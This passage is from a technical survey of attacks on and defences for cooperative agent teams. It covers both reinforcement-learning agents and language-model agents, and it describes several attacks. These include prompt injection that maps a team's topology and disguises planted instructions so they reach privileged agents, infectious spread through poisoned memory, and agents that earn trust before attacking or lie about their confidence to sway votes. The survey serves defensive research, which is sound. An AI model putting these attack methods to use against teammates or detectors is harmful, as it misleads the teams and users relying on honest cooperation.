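The second part of R-MACRL addresses this by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The defender looks for the filter policy $\pi_\zeta$ that gives the best result against the most damaging attack policy $\pi_\xi$:

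$$\max_{\pi_\zeta}\ \min_{\pi_\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi_\xi, \pi_\zeta\Big].$$

The best defense is often to choose randomly among several filters. Suppose one filter keeps the team's reward at 10 against one attack but only 4 against another, and a second filter does the reverse. Either filter alone guarantees only 4. A defender that picks between them with equal probability guarantees 7 on average, because the attacker can't know which filter it will face.

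R-MACRL builds such a mixture in rounds. It keeps a list of attackers and a list of filters, plays every attacker against every filter, and records the average rewards in a table. It then uses the table to calculate an equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that neither side could improve on by switching to anything else on its list. Next, it trains a new attacker against the current mixture of filters and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers, adds both to the lists, and repeats.

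Defences trained this way achieved an expected reward 2% to 11% higher than a single filter in all six tasks. They also did better in two StarCraft tasks where two of the four agents were hostile. These gains are modest, and the equilibrium covers only attacks found during training, so a better-trained attacker might still find an attack that works.

### When one agent refuses to listen

The other channel is open during training. Centralised training needs someone who can see every agent's reward, and the owners of the agents may prefer to keep their rewards private. In consensus-based learning there is no central trainer. All agents see the state and usually each other's actions, but each receives its own reward, and the shared goal is to maximise the average. Each agent therefore keeps an estimate of the team's average reward and another of how much reward will follow from each state. It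 adjusts the parameters of both estimates to fit its own reward, sends them to its neighbours in the network, and then replaces them with a weighted average of what it holds and what it has received:

$$\lambda^i_{t+1} = \sum_{j} c(i,j)\, \tilde{\lambda}^j_t.$$

Here $\tilde{\lambda}^j_t$ are agent $j$'s parameters after its own adjustment, and $c(i,j)$ is the weight agent $i$ gives them. Repeated averaging spreads information about everyone's rewards through the team without revealing the rewards themselves.

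Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that learns from its own reward and sends out its parameters, but doesn't average in the parameters it receives. For example, five agents might all hear each other and give every value equal weight, with four starting at 0 and the fifth staying at 10. After one round of averaging the four are at 2, then at 3.6, then at 4.88, and they continue towards 10. Learning from their own rewards pulls them back a little each time, but in algorithms of this kind those adjustments shrink as training goes on, while the averaging continues at full strength.

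Figura and colleagues proved that the whole team's estimates converge to those that fit the adversary's reward alone. The other agents use these estimates to improve their policies, so they end up serving the adversary's objective even though they follow their own instructions correctly. The proof assumes a single adversary that sends the same values to everyone, a network that is connected on average, and estimates that are linear in their parameters.

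They also ran a simulation with neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Five agents moved around a six-by-six grid, and each lost reward for being far from its own destination and for colliding with others. All five learned to reach their destinations when none was an adversary, but when one was, only the adversary reached its destination. The adversary's reward depended on the other four only through collisions, so once they had adopted its objective, they had no reason to go to their own destinations.

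Most of the attacks on trained teams required access to the victims' weights or long practice against the victims, but this one only requires an agent to skip a step. It may even happen by accident, because an honest agent with a broken receiver would keep sending its own estimates without hearing anyone else's and would pull the team in the same way.

### Trimmed averages

The obvious fix is to ignore extreme values. Suppose an agent receives five reports of the same quantity: 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100. Their average is 24, far from what any of the first four senders reported. If the agent drops the highest and lowest values, the remaining 5, 5 and 6 average 5.33. This is called a trimmed average, and it works here because only one report was far from the rest.

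With two colluders, the reports might be 4, 5, 6, 100 and 100. Dropping one from each end leaves 5, 6 and 100, which average 37, so the agent would have to drop two from each end, leaving only the 6. With three colluders among the five, no amount of trimming helps, because most of the reports are false.

The general rule is to drop the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values, where $F$ is the largest number of bad reports the agent expects. If at most $F$ reports are bad and at least $2F+1$ arrive, every remaining value lies between the lowest and the highest honest report. Suppose a remaining value were higher than every honest one. The $F$ values dropped from the top would be at least as high, so they would be bad too, making $F+1$ bad reports, which is more than the assumed maximum. The guarantee therefore depends on the designer not underestimating the number of bad agents.

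Trimming also throws away honest reports along with false ones, and it can't remove a false report that looks reasonable. If the honest agents report 4, 5, 5 and 6, for example, a liar can report 6 and push the average up a little.

Agents that exchange many parameters at once can be misled even if they trim extreme values of each parameter separately, because their estimate depends on how the parameters combine. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three honest agents estimate the team's average reward with a straight line, which has an intercept and a slope. In one of two possible states, their own rewards are 1, 2 and 3, so the true average is 2. A bad agent keeps sending an intercept of 5 and a slope of −10. Although the honest agents trim each parameter, their estimate for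 that state ends up above 3, which is more than any of them receives there.

In their solution, an agent uses each neighbour's parameters to compute a single number, roughly how far that neighbour's latest reward differed from what it had predicted. The agent trims and averages these numbers instead of the parameters, then uses the result to update its own estimates. A bad neighbour can send any parameters it likes, but they influence the agent only through that one number.

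### How many bad agents can a team tolerate?

In the cases so far, all agents have received the same reports. A Byzantine agent can send different reports to different teammates, which lowers the number of bad agents a team can tolerate.

Suppose three honest agents hold the values 4, 5 and 6 and face two colluders. As the rule requires, each honest agent drops the two lowest and two highest of the five values it sees. The colluders send 0 and 0 to the agent that holds 4, so it sorts 0, 0, 4, 5 and 6 and keeps 4. They send 100 and 100 to the agent that holds 6, which keeps 6, and 0 and 100 to the agent that holds 5, which keeps 5. Trimming keeps every honest agent within the honest range, but none of them moves, and the colluders can prevent agreement forever by repeating this.

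The classical limit on how many traitors a group can tolerate comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described in 1982. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must settle on the same order, and it must be the commander's if the commander is loyal. With three participants and one traitor, this is impossible. If a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and the other lieutenant reports hearing "retreat", the first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. Adding a fourth, loyal participant solves the problem, because each lieutenant can then compare three versions of the order and follow the majority. In general, when participants cannot sign their messages, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of them are traitors.

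That limit assumes that everyone can talk to everyone else. In a sparse network, even a few bad agents may be enough to keep two parts of the team apart, so the pattern of links also matters. The usual condition is $r$-robustness, which requires that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group.

Trimming is sure to work when $r = 2F+1$. If an agent has $2F+1$ neighbours outside its group, up to $F$ of them may be bad and trimming may discard the values of another $F$, but at least one honest outsider still influences the agent. With fewer outside neighbours, two groups could each discard what the other sends and never agree. A fully connected team of five meets the condition for one bad agent, because the smaller of any two groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside it. Meeting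 the condition for two bad agents takes a fully connected team of nine. The condition is stricter than the one-third limit, which would allow one traitor in four and two in seven, because it is sufficient but not always necessary.

Figura, Lin and colleagues use this condition to prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to a common value within fixed bounds, and that their policies settle near a local optimum. They also assume that the bad agents' behaviour eventually stops changing. The guarantee can still allow a considerable loss, because the policies only have to settle near the optimum.

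### Recovering the exact result when only the links are bad

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) removes several of these restrictions by checking messages instead of trimming them. Every agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, and the neighbours pass on what they received, so an agent gets several copies of the same message by different routes. It accepts the most common version if enough copies agree, and otherwise ignores that sender.

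Suppose the adversary can corrupt one transmission at each step, and an agent receives three copies of a teammate's value: 5, 5 and 100. The agent requires two matching copies, so it accepts 5. In general, if at least $r$ routes connect two agents and the adversary can corrupt $F$ transmissions, the agent requires $r - F$ matching copies. As long as $r$ is greater than $2F$, a forged value can't have enough matching copies to be accepted.

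Because the false values drop out completely, the estimates converge to exactly what they would have been without an attack, even if the adversary keeps changing its behaviour. The network still has to satisfy a condition, but engineers can check it quickly, whereas nobody knows an efficient general method for checking $(2F+1)$-robustness. A simple way to meet the new condition is to connect $r$ agents to everyone as relays, though this would be hard for a team that relies on few links.

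In a simulation, ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark while an adversary corrupted one or two links. Teams using the new method earned as much reward as teams that weren't attacked, while teams using trimming or the single-number method earned less.

This exactness depends on a weaker adversary, since Lee and Panagou assume that every agent is honest and only transmissions go wrong. They note that exact recovery is generally impossible when agents themselves are Byzantine. Cross-checking can verify that a message arrived as it was sent, but not that its sender was honest. For example, the agent that refuses to average sends the same misleading parameters to everyone, so all the copies would match and its teammates would accept them.

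### When the messages are genuine and the actions are not

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) considers compromised agents that no message filter would catch. A central policy plans an action for every agent, but some fixed, unknown members can see the plan and secretly do something else. The team sees its own plan, the resulting reward and the next state, all of which are genuine, but not what the compromised members did. Some earlier work on Byzantine teams gives the agents prior probabilities for who might be compromised. Sun and Wang's method does not use these priors or try to identify the compromised members.

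The team's aim is to find a policy that does well against the worst thing the compromised members could do. Let $W(\pi_k)$ be the reward that the policy used in episode $k$ guarantees in that worst case, and let $v^\star$ be the best guarantee that any policy could offer. The team's total shortfall over $K$ episodes is its security regret:

$$\text{Reg}^{\text{sec}}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(v^\star - W(\pi_k)\big).$$

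If this grows more slowly than $K$, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero and the team is learning to protect itself.

An adversary can prevent this by holding back. Sun and Wang construct two one-step problems in which the compromised agent behaves identically and the team sees identical results, but the worst the agent could do differs. Because the team can't tell the problems apart, any learning method must do badly in at least one of them, with an expected shortfall of at least 0.5 per episode when rewards run from 0 to 1. The team's actual rewards may still look perfect throughout. A teammate's good record therefore doesn't prove that the team is safe if that teammate has never had a reason to do its worst.

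Sun and Wang measure this missing information as a response gap, $D_K$, the total difference between the rewards that the team could expect against the attacker's actual behaviour and those that it would get against the worst possible behaviour. Their learning method keeps the expected security regret to about

$$H^2 S \sqrt{AK} + \mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of possible joint actions. If the attacker always does its worst, the gap is zero and the average shortfall falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. An attacker that always does its worst is thus easier to learn from than one that waits.

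The method is far from practical use. It depends on a planning step for which Sun and Wang know no efficient algorithm, and it needs a central planner, which many of the teams described here don't have. The bound also rises with $A$, which multiplies with every agent added.

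## How are teams of language-model agents attacked, and how well do filters and voting protect them?

The trained agents described so far exchange lists of numbers, so a false message can only distort an estimate. Language-model agents exchange text, which can also carry instructions. An agent reading a teammate's report cannot reliably tell the findings from a command that someone has planted in it. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) say such failures start when agents trust each other's messages by default. Their survey covers three ways attacks can enter a team.

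An attacker with no access to the team can still poison its inputs by planting instructions in something a member will read, such as a web page or a document. That member may mistake the instructions for part of its task and include them in its report, so the next agent receives them from a teammate rather than an outside source. In a programming team, the agent that looks up documentation may be unable to change files, but the engineer agent that relies on its summary can.

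An attacker can also control a team member and have it argue for wrong answers. This needs no hidden command, because ordinary arguments persuade its teammates.

The last route is corrupted memory. Many teams store notes, past conversations or documents, like the message pool in Hong and colleagues' software company. A false entry keeps doing harm after the agent that wrote it is gone, and it can reach agents that never exchanged messages with the writer. Jing and colleagues warn that such damage is much harder to undo in a team than in a single agent.

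### When does an infection die out?

Some text and images spread through a team like an infection, because they make an agent misbehave and also pass them on to other agents. *Agent Smith* (2024) applied this idea to agents that handle both images and text, and claims in its title that a single image can compromise a million of them. Whether an infection spreads that far depends on two rates. The infection rate $\beta$ is the probability that a healthy agent becomes infected when an infected agent sends it something. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the probability that an infected agent becomes healthy again during a round, for example because the harmful item drops out of its memory.

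Suppose the agents pair off at random in every round, and in each pair one speaks and the other listens. If a share $p$ of the agents is infected, the expected change in one round is

$$\Delta p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\, p\,(1-p) - \gamma\, p.$$

The first term counts new infections. It contains a half because an infected agent speaks in only half of its rounds, and $1-p$ because its listener has to be healthy to become newly infected. The second term counts recoveries. When few agents are infected, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the infection grows if $\beta/2$ is larger than $\gamma$ and dies out otherwise.

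With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the number of infected agents at first grows by 30% per round, so one infected agent becomes about 14 after ten rounds. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes about 26 rounds and a millionfold increase about 53, so the operators of a million agents have only about twice as long to react as the operators of a thousand. Growth slows as healthy agents become scarce, and it stops when a share $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$ of the agents, here 75%, is infected.

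Suppose the operators install a filter that stops 60% of transmissions. This lowers $\beta$ to 0.32, which is still above $2\gamma = 0.2$, so the infection levels off at 37.5% of the agents. The filter has to stop at least 75% of transmissions to end the outbreak. Without a filter, $\beta$ stays at 0.8, and the operators could end the outbreak by cleaning 40% of the infected agents in every round. But if nothing ever removes the harmful item, $\gamma$ is zero and even a very good filter only slows the spread. This is roughly what happens when nobody deletes a poisoned entry from a shared store.

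The calculation assumes that any agent can meet any other. But most working teams have a fixed topology, a set pattern of who sends messages to whom, which limits where an infection can spread.

### Following the team's own lines of communication

That limit can make a team look safer than it is. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested two existing attacks, one of which uses deceptive pop-up windows, on single agents and on teams. The attacks succeeded against single agents in 36.7% to 76.7% of cases, depending on the attack and the model, but never succeeded against teams built with the open-source frameworks Magentic-One, LangManus or OWL.

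However, the two figures measure different things. A single agent failed if it clicked on the pop-up or gave a wrong output, while a team failed only if it carried out a harmful action such as deleting a file. In a LangManus case that Liang and colleagues examined, the pop-up could plant instructions in the browsing agent, but the instructions did not reach the agents that could act on them. The 0% is therefore little evidence of how easily the team's members can be fooled.

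Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to get a harmful instruction from an exposed agent to one with more privileges. Their attacker can't read the agents' messages and doesn't know the topology, but it can send ordinary requests, see the final answers, and place content where an exposed agent will read it. It starts with requests that lead the team to reveal its members, their roles and who hands work to whom. Across five topologies, the resulting maps scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented agents and links. The attacker then picks a route to the more privileged agent and disguises the instruction so that, to each agent along the way, it looks like part of that agent's own work to pass on.

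To choose the route, the attacker estimates how contamination builds up. Each agent $i$ has a level $T_i$ between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated), which changes each round according to

$$T_i(t) = T_i(t-1) + \big(1 - T_i(t-1)\big)\, \bar{T}_i(t-1)^{\,q}.$$

Here $\bar{T}_i$ is the average level of the agents that send messages to $i$, and the exponent $q > 1$ further reduces the effect of faint contamination. If an agent hears from one contaminated and one clean teammate, the average is 0.5. With $q = 1.4$, the agent's own level rises to 0.38 after one round and to 0.61 after two, assuming the senders' levels don't change. With three clean teammates and one contaminated, it reaches only 0.14 after one round. Clean teammates thus dilute an attack, but repeated exposure offsets the dilution, and contamination never falls because the formula has no recovery term. In tests on Magentic-One,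 the formula predicted fairly well which agents would be most affected but somewhat overestimated how strongly.

The attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs across 180 combinations of framework, topology, model, type of input and goal. Half of the combinations had a harmless diversion as the goal, such as running irrelevant diagnostic commands, and half had a harmful action. The choice of model affected the success rate most. Teams running Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the easiest to compromise and teams running GPT-4o the hardest, though newer models have since replaced both. Teams arranged as stars or trees were easier to compromise than chains or meshes, because a central agent relays an instruction with little loss, while a longer or more crowded route gives agents more chances to reword or reject it.

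The attack worked much less often without knowledge of the topology. When the attacker skipped the mapping and flooded the team with the instruction, harmful actions on a tree-shaped Magentic-One team with GPT-4o fell from 46% of runs to 6%. Other settings showed similar drops. Keeping the topology secret would therefore be a useful defence if teams didn't reveal it so readily when asked.

Liang and colleagues also attacked two published applications, a research assistant with eight agents and a financial trading system with twelve, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. This success rate is not comparable with the others because the attacker could revise its text up to ten times per scenario and needed four rounds on average. In two of the three failures, the planted content ended up in saved files that no agent read again. In the third, it had to pass through a channel that carried market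 figures, which left little room for instructions. This suggests limiting agents to exchanging numbers or fixed fields wherever they don't need free text.

The same study proposes a defence called T-Guard. It compares what an exposed agent saw with what the agent wrote, lowers the trust score of agents whose output doesn't match, and bars agents with low scores from risky actions. T-Guard cut the average attack success rate from about 48% to 5%, so it stopped roughly nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked. Liang and colleagues say it blocked 94.8% of attacks, but that figure includes attacks that would have failed without it. Its detector wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless runs. Half of the test runs contained an attack. If only one in 1,000 did, the same rate would produce about 35 false alarms for every real attack. The main tests used the attack that T-Guard was designed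 to stop, and no attacker tried to get around it.

### Persuading teammates in a debate

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, and the team takes a majority vote. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put one adversary with two honest agents, all running Qwen 1.5 14B, a model from early 2024. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the vote's accuracy fell from 59% in the first turn to 35.8% in the third.

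The honest agents' own accuracy dropped from about 65% to 45% over the three turns, which means they were adopting wrong answers. The adversary's vote alone can't explain why the accuracy of the team's vote fell after the first turn, because it was already counted in that turn. The team's accuracy fell further than either honest agent's because, with one vote lost to the adversary, both honest agents usually had to be right. The same pattern appeared on medical questions, where the team's accuracy fell from 28.6% to 16.8%.

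In later experiments with newer models, errors still spread through discussion, but how much they spread varied with the model and the task. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, rewrote the instructions of three agents in each team. On commonsense questions in a randomly connected team, the attack's success rate rose from 32% after one round to 42% after three when the agents ran GPT-4o-mini. With the weaker Qwen3-8B, it rose from 41% to 75%. With GPT-4o-mini, the final rate was between 33% and 50% on commonsense questions, depending on topology, but only 10% to 14% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Agents can redo a calculation themselves, which may make them harder to talk out of the right answer.

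Honest agents can also persuade hostile ones. When Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, told three of five agents to mislead the group, some of the three switched to the correct answer during the discussion. This partly explains why majority voting did better than expected with a hostile majority. It also shows a weakness in such tests, because a real attacker would be unlikely to abandon its aim after a good argument.

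### Flagging the agent that sounds different

A filter trained on known attacks may miss new ones. Miao and colleagues' defence, BlindGuard, learns only from conversations in which no agent misbehaves. It turns each agent's reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combines it with the average vectors of the agent's neighbours and of the whole team. During training, it adds random noise to some vectors to imitate abnormal agents and learns to distinguish them from the rest. Once deployed, it flags the agents whose combined vectors are least like the others and cuts their links.

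In a star-shaped team, with one agent in the centre and the others connected only to it, BlindGuard reduced the attack's success rate on commonsense questions from 50.3% to 22%. A detector trained on labelled attacks identified the compromised agents perfectly in this test, yet the attack still succeeded 19.3% of the time, so BlindGuard came close to the best that detection could achieve. BlindGuard also did better when the type of attack changed. When Miao and colleagues trained the other detector on rewritten instructions and tested it on poisoned memory, it ranked a compromised agent as more suspicious than an honest one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BlindGuard did so 73% to 79% of the time.

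These results depend partly on the test set-up, because exactly three agents were compromised in every test and BlindGuard always flagged three. A version that flagged every agent above a fixed score did about as well against rewritten instructions in most topologies, but it was noticeably weaker against poisoned memory in two of the four topologies. In the randomly connected team, 15% of poisoned-memory attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 8.7% against the original.

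Miao and colleagues describe a star-shaped team in which BlindGuard wrongly flagged the central agent but did no harm. A compromised outer agent had given the centre a wrong answer, and cutting off the centre stopped that answer from spreading because the outer agents had no other links. The error was also harmless because each agent could answer the question alone, whereas a programming team that lost its only coordinator would probably stop working. Missing a compromised outer agent is more dangerous, since it can mislead the centre, which then misleads everyone.

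Miao and colleagues also tested BlindGuard against an adaptive attack. They told the compromised agents to imitate the reasoning behind the correct answer while defending a wrong one, so that their replies would sound normal. The attack's success rate after three rounds was 21% to 28%, about the same as before. But they don't report its success rate against an undefended team, so this attack may have been weaker to begin with. In another test, one compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from its partners, and BlindGuard still roughly halved the attack's success rate in the star-shaped team.

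In Miao and colleagues' error analysis, BlindGuard missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible objections, which suggests a more effective way to attack. It also sometimes flagged honest agents that reasoned in an unusual way. BlindGuard measures how far an agent departs from the group, which is a poor indicator of who is truthful when the group is wrong or the liar is careful.

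### Trusting agents with a good record

Ebrahimi and colleagues' defence ignores how an agent sounds and tracks its results. Every agent starts with a credibility score $c_i$ of, say, 0.5. A coordinator combines the agents' answers and gives more weight to those with higher scores. A judge then gives the team's final answer a reward $r$ between −1 and 1, and the scores change according to how much each agent contributed to that answer:

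$$c_i \leftarrow c_i\,(1 + \eta\, k_i\, r).$$

Here $k_i$ is agent $i$'s contribution and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. When the agents don't communicate, $k_i$ can be calculated from the average change in reward when the agent's answer is added to those of various groups of its teammates. When they do communicate, a language model estimates $k_i$ from the conversation.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small models, usually with three of them hostile. On GSM8K, giving the coordinator credibility scores raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 team from 65% to 75.5%, but plain majority voting beat the scores on that benchmark. Most other combinations of model and task also improved with the scores, though one fell by seven points. On mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed around 31% with anywhere from one to four hostile agents.

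Credibility scoring's claimed tolerance of a hostile majority depends on the judge, GPT-4o mini, which was stronger than the agents and which the adversary could not compromise. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced it with a small Llama model, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini misjudged answers to programming problems. A single Llama agent solved 32% of these problems before any discussion, but the team with credibility scores solved at most 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is good enough to make the method work, giving it the task directly may be better.

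They did not test an adversary that knows about the scores, and they say a cleverer adversary might evade them. One obvious strategy would be to earn trust before attacking. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and each of the five agents contributes equally to 20 good answers. Each answer raises every score by 2%, taking it from 0.5 to about 0.74 after all 20. If a hostile member then supplies 60% of a thoroughly bad answer, it loses only 6% of its score and keeps about 0.70. It could do considerable harm before its score reflected its behavior. The method therefore works better against agents that are consistently bad than against agents that behave well until they attack.

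### Trusting confident agents

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CP-WBFT, a confidence-weighted voting system, works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. Each agent gives an answer and receives a confidence score. It adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The team then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, so one confident agent can override six unsure ones.

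The simpler way to obtain the scores is to ask each agent to state its confidence. The other is to use a probe, a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which estimates whether the model's answer is correct from its internal activations. With the probe, the team's final answer was correct on every question in both mathematics and a safety task, whatever the topology. When every agent could communicate with every other, all seven ended up with the right answer.

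Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models answer them well and weak ones badly. Even ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Their "Byzantine" agents were also much milder than the term suggests. In the fully connected mathematics test with stated confidence, 70% of the initial answers were correct, so even if the one honest agent got everything right, the six faulty ones must have been right about 65% of the time. On the safety task, where the faulty agents were weaker, stated confidence helped little and sometimes hurt. When the agents were connected in a tree, the share with the right answer fell from 20% to 9%.

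An agent can exploit a voting rule that relies on stated confidence by lying about its own. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested such a defence, which was said to survive six faulty agents. The team had four strong agents, two weak but honest ones, and one hostile agent that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, with all agents connected, average accuracy fell from 69% to 14.3%. The strong agents, which ran GPT-5, fell from 85% to 17% because they deferred to the hostile agent. On 100 mathematics problems, the average fell from 52.7% to 42.3%.

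This attack doesn't apply directly to the probe, because the agent doesn't report the probe's score. But the probe needs access to the internal activations of every agent, including the hostile one. An operator who runs all the models has that access, but one whose team includes other people's agents generally doesn't. Zheng and colleagues' main experiments don't include an agent that tries to deceive the probe.

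Lee and colleagues propose that the receiver do the scoring instead. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers for correctness. If it expects at most $F$ bad neighbours, it discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and then reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. Against the same liar, average accuracy stayed at 69.5% on the commonsense questions and rose only from 53.7% to 54.1% on the mathematics problems. The method also needs more model calls. Each agent makes one at the start and two in every round, so seven agents would need 49 calls for three rounds.

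Lee and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently connected team, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This offers no protection if a wrong answer convinces the agent that scores it, and an adaptive attack on this method would try to write such an answer. The liar in the main comparison instead relies on false confidence, which exploits CP-WBFT but has no effect on a receiver that ignores it.

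### Why these claims do not break the one-third limit

Zheng and colleagues say that their agents often exceed the one-third limit from the Byzantine generals problem. That limit applies to a harder task, in which a method must work in every case, whatever the traitors do. Their result is an average over ten selected questions, with weak models as the traitors, so it doesn't meet that standard or contradict the limit.

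The experiments also give honest agents help that the generals lack. A lieutenant who hears both "attack" and "retreat" can't work out which order the commander gave. Ebrahimi and colleagues' teams have a judge that the adversary can't corrupt, so the agents don't have to settle among themselves whom to believe. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent can check the others' answers by solving the problem itself. If six agents say that 17 times 23 is 401, a seventh can calculate that it is 391 and ignore the majority.

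Agents in real teams can check some answers themselves, for example by testing a piece of code or reworking a calculation, so a capable minority may be enough to reach the right answer. But if only one agent has read a document or spoken to the user, its teammates have to rely on its account, and confidence-weighted voting offers little protection if that agent is lying.

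## How is a team trained against an adversary?

Adversarial training changes how a team's members behave by giving them practice with hostile partners, whereas filters, trimmed averages and voting rules limit what members accept from each other.

Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the team's expected reward when the team follows the joint policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows the policy $\nu$. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of adversary policies that fit within the attack budget. The objective is then

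$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{B}}\ J(\pi,\nu).$$

Training a team against an adversary has the same form as Xue and colleagues' contest between message filters and attackers, but here the agents' own policies are the defence. The team looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the worst attack the adversary's budget allows. Researchers call this a minimax objective. The budget is necessary because an adversary with unlimited power could reduce every team policy to the same poor result, leaving the team nothing to learn from.

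Nobody can search through every possible attack on a neural network, so in practice a second learner stands in for the minimum. A typical training loop has these steps:

1. Give the team and the adversary random starting policies.
2. Freeze the adversary. Let the team play many episodes against it, and adjust the team's policies to raise the reward.
3. Freeze the team. Let the adversary play many episodes, and adjust its policy to lower the reward.
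4. Return to step 2, and stop when neither side improves much.
5. Discard the adversary and deploy the team.

The adversary has to keep learning, or the team will learn to beat only a single fixed adversary, as Xue and colleagues' first filter did. Even then, if the adversary settles on a mediocre attack, the team learns to withstand only that level of attack, and engineers can mistakenly think it is safer than it is.

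### What caution costs

A small example shows what a team may give up. A loyal agent must choose action A, B or C before it knows whether its teammate is loyal or hostile. The teammate plays A if loyal and B if hostile, and it is hostile with probability $p$.

| Agent's choice | Reward if the teammate is loyal | Reward if the teammate is hostile | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | $10 - 10p$ |
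| B | 6 | 6 | $6$ |
| C | 9 | 7 | $9 - 2p$ |

Suppose first that C doesn't exist. A is better than B as long as $10 - 10p$ is more than 6, so the agent should switch to B once $p$ passes 0.4. It then earns 6 instead of 10 with a loyal teammate, losing 4 points in clean performance.

With C available, the agent should switch from A to C much sooner, once $p$ passes 0.125. But the switch now lowers clean performance by only 1 point, because C earns 9 with a loyal teammate. B is never the best choice, since C always earns at least 7.

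The hostile teammate is equally dangerous in both versions, and A earns nothing against it in either. The team gives up different amounts for robustness because only the second version allows a cautious form of cooperation. Some real tasks allow this too. For example, if catching an animal takes two predators, they can hunt in threes and still succeed when one turns hostile, although they cover less ground. When a task requires every member to do its part, the only safe option may be to work alone.

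During training, engineers set $p$ by deciding how often the adversary appears. If it appears in every episode, the agent learns to always play C, and keeps doing so when deployed in a team where everyone is loyal.

An agent that could tell a loyal teammate from a hostile one would do better than any fixed choice. It would play A with a loyal teammate and C with a hostile one, for an expected reward of $10 - 3p$. At $p = 0.2$ that is 9.4, compared with 8.6 for always playing C.

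### Where the method comes from

The alternating loop was first used on single robots with neural network policies. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted policies that would still work when a robot's weight or the floor's friction differed from the simulator's. They reasoned that any such mismatch acts like an extra force. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a push against the robot's motion where it touches the ground. They therefore trained an adversary to push the robot at chosen points, such as a walking robot's feet, instead of listing every possible mismatch.

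The adversary's attack budget is the largest force it may use. A budget of zero makes the method the same as ordinary training. Learning becomes unstable if the budget is too large, and in the extreme case the robot can never complete its task.

The adversary learned some clever attacks, including one on a robot cart that had to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart could have handled a push the other way by slowing down, but this push made it go even faster and risk running out of track.

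Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated robots, with and without the adversary. They then froze the policies and trained new adversaries against them. The policies from adversarial training performed better against these new adversaries and under most changes in mass and friction.

Policies trained against an adversary did well even when nothing disturbed them. The best policy for a two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 after ordinary training, a gain of about 8%. For a running robot, the scores were 5,444 and 5,093, a gain of about 7%. On two other robots the best scores fell by about 1%, and on the balancing task both methods reached the maximum score.

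In the example with A, B and C, caution always lowers clean performance because the agent already knows the value of every action. A robot that is still learning doesn't know these values, and ordinary training often leaves it with a poor gait. An adversary makes it practise the situations in which it is most likely to fall, which can improve its walking in general. Adversarial training can therefore raise clean performance when ordinary training doesn't find the best policy. However, these experiments used single robots, and the disturbance always came from outside the robot.

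### Putting antagonists in the team

Any member of a team may be the adversary, and the others don't know which one. An early method for this case, M3DDPG, trained each agent to prepare for all its teammates working against it. This assumption is very pessimistic, and an agent learns little from it if the task is too hard to do alone.

Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) proposed a more moderate scheme, the Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Each position in the team has two policies, one loyal and one antagonistic. Before every episode, ARTS randomly assigns a fixed share of the positions to antagonists. In a team of four with a share of one half, the antagonists might take positions 1 and 3 in one episode and positions 2 and 3 in the next. Loyal agents learn from the team's reward, and antagonists learn from its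 negative. The antagonists can see who is on which side, but the loyal agents can't, so they have to find behaviour that works in a team containing both.

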